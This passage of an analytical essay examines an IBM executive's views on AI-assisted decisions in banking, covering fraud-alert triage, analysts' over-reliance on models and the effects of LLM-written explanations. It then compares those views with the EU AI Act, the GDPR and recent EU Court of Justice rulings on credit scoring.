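where *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *d* the chance that the analyst will recognise it, *L* the loss from a missed fraud and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose 16 seconds of an analyst's time cost 20 cents, a missed fraud costs 10,000 euros and the analyst catches half of the real ones. The bank should then review any alert with more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of being real. A sample screen in Baudel's slides labels an alert an "Obvious False Positive" at 90 per cent confidence. If that score is accurate, the chance of fraud is 1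 in 10, and on these figures nobody should close the alert unseen.

IBM's software lets a company enter gains and losses of this kind, which is probably its most useful feature. The company still has to decide whose losses count. A bank that enters only its own fines and refunds will close more alerts than one that also counts the trouble caused to its customers.

The bank must also check the alerts that the model closes, 15,000 a day in this example, because a fraud among them would not show up in the analysts' results. If analysts re-examined 45,000 closed alerts, chosen at random, and found no fraud, the bank could be about 95 per cent confident that the model was missing fewer than one fraud a day, provided the analysts can recognise fraud. At 16 seconds each, the check would take 200 hours, which equals the time saved at the first stage in two and a half days. The bank could spare that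 time, but it would have to repeat the check as fraud changes.

### The bank whose analysts stopped checking

People's judgement can also change as they work with a model. IBM's 2023 paper on augmentation describes the investment arm of a large European bank that used AI on its money-laundering alerts, of which as many as 95 to 99 per cent may be irrelevant. The model removed 30 per cent of the irrelevant alerts without increasing the bank's risk exposure, and sorted the rest into risk categories. At first the analysts reviewed the model's assessments carefully. After a few months they were following them without considering the cases, although some alerts still concealed real risks. IBM does not report how many of these the analysts missed.

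This case is awkward for Desbiolles, because he treats adoption as the main obstacle to AI. By that standard the project succeeded, since the analysts used the system and evidently trusted it. IBM's paper suggests voluntary adoption as one measure of success, but notes that it does not show how well people use a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between compliance and appropriate reliance. People who accept everything an accurate system recommends may get good results, but they are only complying. They rely on it appropriately when they can also recognise its wrong advice.

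The case also exposes a weakness in AI Decision Coordination. A bank that measured its analysts in the first month would have found that they worked well with the model and assigned them cases on that basis. By the sixth month, the results in the table's "analyst with model" column might have become identical to those in the "model alone" column. A bank therefore needs to repeat the comparison and include some wrong recommendations in the test cases, because analysts who accept a correct recommendation may not have checked it.

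Barot prefers that people form their own view first. The system can offer its suggestion after the person has provisionally decided, or the two can judge separately and leave disagreements to someone else. Both approaches would probably reduce blind agreement, but they use up the time the model was supposed to save. Sixteen seconds is also very little time to deliberate, and Barot notes that very short deliberation makes people follow the algorithm more closely.

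### Do explanations help?

In 2019, Desbiolles expected employees to judge recommendations critically once they could see the evidence. The newest experiment on the question, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), gives reason to doubt this. Some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate.

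An exploratory analysis suggests why. People in every group followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Those who saw only the prediction were best at telling. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of that extra reliance was on incorrect predictions. A fluent argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive, and it may hide the oddness that would otherwise make the reader suspicious.

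The explanations in the experiment were persuasive or narrative prose, which is not quite what Desbiolles had in mind. A Crédit Mutuel adviser who gets an answer about car insurance along with the relevant clause can check the answer against it, which isn't possible with only a well-written paragraph about why the answer is right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against giving advisers that kind of paragraph than against showing them the clause.

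IBM's paper argues for explanations much as Desbiolles did. It cites a study in which people with and without a computer science background judged a simulated robot's explanations differently, and infers that users are more likely to trust a system that explains itself in their own terms. That may well be true, but the participants were rating explanations, and a company that wants better decisions should test its explanations on cases where the AI is wrong.

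### Augmentation when the machine decides alone

IBM promises to augment people, but its own method sometimes leaves them out of decisions. IBM's paper acknowledges this tension and suggests that decisions by AI alone may "paradoxically" augment human performance, because people can spend their time where they are more useful. Its example is a European bank that used AI to screen transfers for fraud. The model had already reduced false alerts, but the clerks still felt overwhelmed and missed a good deal of fraud. According to the analysis, the model should settle some alerts alone, because only 0.1 per cent of them mattered and the clerks had little chance of spotting those. For other alerts, a clerk should telephone the customer, and the most suspicious could go to both the clerks and a specialist team.

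This is a sensible division of labour, and it augments the fraud team as a whole. But it seems to conflict with the same paper's advice that AI should not operate independently of people, and with its statement a few paragraphs earlier that a human expert can review each anomaly as "the ultimate decision maker". The paper raises the possibility of AI deciding alone in situations with "no potential adverse impact on humans", but fraud screening does not meet that condition, because a missed fraud can cost a customer money.

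The word "augment" also obscures who benefits. IBM warns that a tool that makes one employee more capable can make a colleague's work redundant. The bank in Baudel's example could spend the 80 hours a day it saves on harder investigations or employ ten fewer people, and its success rate might be the same either way.

Desbiolles has moved some way towards letting the machine act. In an undated podcast with his IBM colleague Paolo Sironi, he describes AI as a co-worker rather than a tool. According to Sironi's summary in *AI is what you will make of it*, Desbiolles wants people to develop "let-go" behaviours while staying in control. He also expects the relationship between customer and banker to involve four parties, since each person will have an AI agent. The participants in the 2024 panel he joined were more cautious. According to Artefact's summary, which does not attribute the point to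 him, the context determines whether AI, people or both do best.

People can let a model decide and still stay in control if somebody sets the threshold, samples the closed cases and has the authority to take decisions back from the model. Responsibility then has to be divided in the same way. The *ObjectivAIze* slides propose that the designer of a system and its user share liability, as in aviation. That seems fairer than placing all the liability on an analyst who has 16 seconds per alert and already sees the model's answer on the screen.

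## What European law now requires, and how his approach compares

Desbiolles has said very little on record about regulation. In 2019 he complained that European schools neglected teamwork and critical thinking, and said he was fighting for change as a member of the "Conseil de coopération économique (CCE) pour l'Union européenne", which he described as dealing with AI and its effects on work and skills. The EU treaties establish no such council, despite its official-sounding name, and he mentioned it in connection with education, not law.

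His 2022 article for Societe Generale does not mention the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed fourteen months earlier. He does not seem to discuss the Act in any interview from 2023 to 2026 either. The closest he comes is the 2024 panel. According to Artefact's summary of it, companies must prepare for questions about who is accountable for decisions, especially in healthcare and finance. The summary does not attribute this point to any speaker.

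IBM's position is much clearer. In January 2020 its policy staff called for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI, stricter where the risk is higher, instead of rules on the technology itself. Jean-Marc Leclerc, IBM's director of EU policy, still stressed risk-based regulation in *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024), an interview for the software industry association BSA. *Responsible AI*, an episode of the podcast Smart Talks with IBM featuring the company's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, presents regulation as critical to accountable AI. The episode is a paid advertisement, and its page directs listeners to watsonx.governance. IBM therefore supports rules that its software helps customers follow. Desbiolles has not said whether he agrees with his employer, though he may well.

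### From seven guidelines to a postponed law

The Commission's expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, two months after Desbiolles's article. Francesca Rossi was IBM's member of the group. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The terms Desbiolles later used overlap with most of these requirements.

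Artefact's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics* (2022), a white paper produced with IBM, illustrates the guidelines' first requirement with a bank loan. An employee confirms or rejects the system's recommendation and tells the customer the reasons for the final decision. The guidelines were not binding, so in 2022 a bank could choose whether to do this, subject to the data protection law that already applied.

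The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, made parts of the guidelines legally binding. It bans a few practices, places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems with few obligations. For high-risk systems, it distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for itself under its own name is both provider and deployer, even if it uses IBM's tools.

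Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date the EU put them off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the lack of finished technical standards as one reason. IBM had noted in November 2023 that work on a European standard for human oversight was only starting. The dates that matter to a bank in December 2026 are these:

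| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

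The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose compliance date moved to December 2027. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm COBALT warns companies not to overlook the transparency duties, which kept their original date of August 2026. A bank must already make sure that customers who talk to its virtual assistant know it is a machine, unless this is obvious.

If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type of system, not the individual copy, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies after it. This rewards companies for installing models early and leaving them unchanged. Desbiolles recommends continuous improvement, which is better practice but more likely to bring a model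 under the new rules. It is unclear whether routine retraining on recent loans would count as a significant change.

### Data and bias

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the data used to develop it is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

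Desbiolles asks for much the same result, but his 2019 remedy was software that corrects bias while a system runs. Article 10 covers an earlier stage, including where the data came from, how people labelled it and what is missing from it. It also specifically covers cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in lending, where refused applicants leave no repayment record.

To look for bias, a company may need data it would otherwise avoid. Comparing loan approvals by ethnic origin, unlike comparing them by sex, requires what European law calls a special category of personal data. Companies may normally process such data only under narrow exceptions. Artefact warns against simply deleting it, partly because a company that has done so may stop checking for bias.

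The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk, but they must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A bank that relied on IBM's monitoring software would therefore have to test for bias without giving IBM access to the data, which should be easier for a bank like Crédit Mutuel that hosts its own systems.

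Desbiolles's strongest claim about bias is that it will persist "by design" until AI teams are diverse. The Act mentions diverse development teams only as something that voluntary codes of conduct may encourage, and does not require them. The evidence for his claim is thin, so lawmakers were probably right to regulate the data and the testing instead.

### Transparency and oversight

Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. This is close to what Desbiolles wants for employees, but it is mostly information about the system as a whole, whereas he promised them the evidence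 behind each answer.

Desbiolles's approach is closest to the law on human oversight, which Article 14 covers. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. In 2022 Desbiolles wrote that employees with critical thinking and "free will" would know "why, when, and how to use it – or not!", where "or not" amounts to the right to disregard the system.

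Desbiolles relies mainly on the employee's qualities, while the EU AI Act places duties on two organisations. The provider must build in the means of oversight or specify them. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer may think critically and still follow every recommendation if her manager questions each override or if she has twenty seconds per file. In his articles, Desbiolles covers competence and training at length but does not discuss authority.

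Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using one at work. Force Ouvrière would have welcomed that rule in 2016, but it probably would not have helped the union, because an assistant that sorts customers' emails is unlikely to be high-risk.

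The law on training has moved away from Desbiolles's approach. The Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development. The European Union states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level, and gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason. A company that follows his advice on change management would do more than the law now requires.

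### Assessing harm before the first loan

Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most private companies are exempt, but not those that use AI to score individuals' credit or price their life and health insurance. The deployer must identify who will be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It must then notify the authority that supervises the market.

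Desbiolles's approach has no step comparable to Article 27, which makes the bank start with the applicants. He asks each company to define what ethics means in its own context, and a good definition might lead to a similar exercise. But he usually asks what will make people adopt a system, and the staff who use a system can like it even if it harms applicants they never meet.

His framework would also not give a bank enough proof that its model complies with the law. A provider of a high-risk credit model needs a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs and a formal assessment that the model meets the requirements. Desbiolles says that companies have to show they are reducing bias, but he treats this as a source of competitive advantage. From December 2027, a provider that cannot show it is reducing bias risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide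 turnover, and for a large company the higher of the two limits applies.

### Two similar tools in the same bank

Annex III lists AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank could train two models on the same account records, using the same technique and nearly the same variables. Annex III would cover the model that estimates whether a customer will repay a personal loan, but not the one that estimates whether a payment from her account is fraudulent.

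| | Personal credit score | Payment fraud alert |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Yes | No |
| Examination of data for bias | Provider must do it | Optional under the AI Act |
| Human oversight | Provider and bank must arrange it | Optional under the AI Act |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Bank must do it | Not required |
| Explanation for the customer | AI Act and data protection law | Data protection law, in some cases |

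The reasons for the exception are that fraudsters adapt, a bank may have to stop a payment within seconds, and a detailed explanation could help a criminal avoid the next check. Yet a wrongly blocked account can leave somebody unable to pay the rent, and a biased model could wrongly block some groups more often than others. The AI Act allows the bank to use sensitive data to check for such bias but does not require it to check.

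The exception also covers the work in which IBM's researchers most readily proposed letting a model decide alone. Article 14 would not help the analysts in Baudel's example.

The two tools can be hard to separate. Suppose the fraud model flags a loan applicant's payslip as possibly false, and the bank uses that flag in her credit score. The bank is now using a fraud signal to judge creditworthiness, and it would be risky to assume the exception covers the combined system. The list covers only individuals, so a model that scores companies falls outside it, although a sole trader still counts as an individual.

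Desbiolles wants trust in every system, so the distinction would matter little to him. His approach is broader than the Act here. A bank that applied his approach seriously would explain and test its fraud model too, whereas one that aimed only to comply with the Act could skip most of that work.

### What a refused customer can demand today

The postponement does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

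In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that this can cover a credit score. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would not have made a decision.

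The ruling weakens the idea that human sign-off is enough. In the white paper's loan example, an employee confirms or rejects each recommendation. If she confirms nearly every one, she may be exercising little judgement. Although the Court set no percentage and its case concerned an outside agency, its reasoning suggests that a bank should examine how often, and why, its staff depart from a score. That would have been difficult for the bank in IBM's paper whose analysts stopped considering the cases.

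In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month, because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The Court held that the explanation must describe, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but describing how far different data would have changed the result might be.

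Suppose a bank requires a score of 70 and an applicant receives 64. The bank reruns the model with one entry changed and finds that two years in her present job, instead of five months, would have raised her score to 73. She learns far more from this than from a list of forty weights, and if her file has the wrong starting date, she knows what to correct. But many other changes might also have raised her score to 70 or more, and the bank chooses which to mention.

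A company cannot refuse just because it calls the method a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right against the deployer. A person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so it can cover a loan that an employee refused after reading a score. Article 86 was not among the postponed sections and formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so a customer who relied on Article 86 today would have a doubtful claim. She may never have a valid claim if the bank keeps using an exempt older model.

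Desbiolles and the Court both want explanations that ordinary people can understand. He wants them to restore the customer's trust, while the Court wants them to enable the customer to challenge the decision. A good explanation by the Court's standard might reduce the customer's trust in the bank, and a company that judged explanations by customer satisfaction could easily miss that.

### Can the machine decide alone?

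Desbiolles said in 2022 that in some cases AI "will be privileged". This does not necessarily mean that nobody reviews the result, but IBM's method for dividing up decisions allows a model to act alone.

Article 14 does not forbid that, but it requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk. The Act demands case-by-case approval only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must confirm a match. A bank could therefore let a credit model decide routine applications if trained staff monitored the results, could reopen any case and had the authority to switch the model off. Without that oversight, the bank could not rely on the model just because it had the best success rate.

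The GDPR is the tighter constraint, and it affects refusals far more than approvals, because an applicant who gets her loan has little to contest. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. The model approves the 400 with the highest scores and refuses the 300 with the lowest, and loan officers decide the rest. If 97 per cent of the refusals are correct, nine people who would have repaid are turned away without anyone having considered their applications. IBM's method could still recommend automating both the approvals and the refusals, because the model is reliable for both.

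The bank could keep the automatic approvals and send the 300 likely refusals to loan officers. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours. They would protect the nine applicants only if the officers had enough information, time and independence to disagree with the score.
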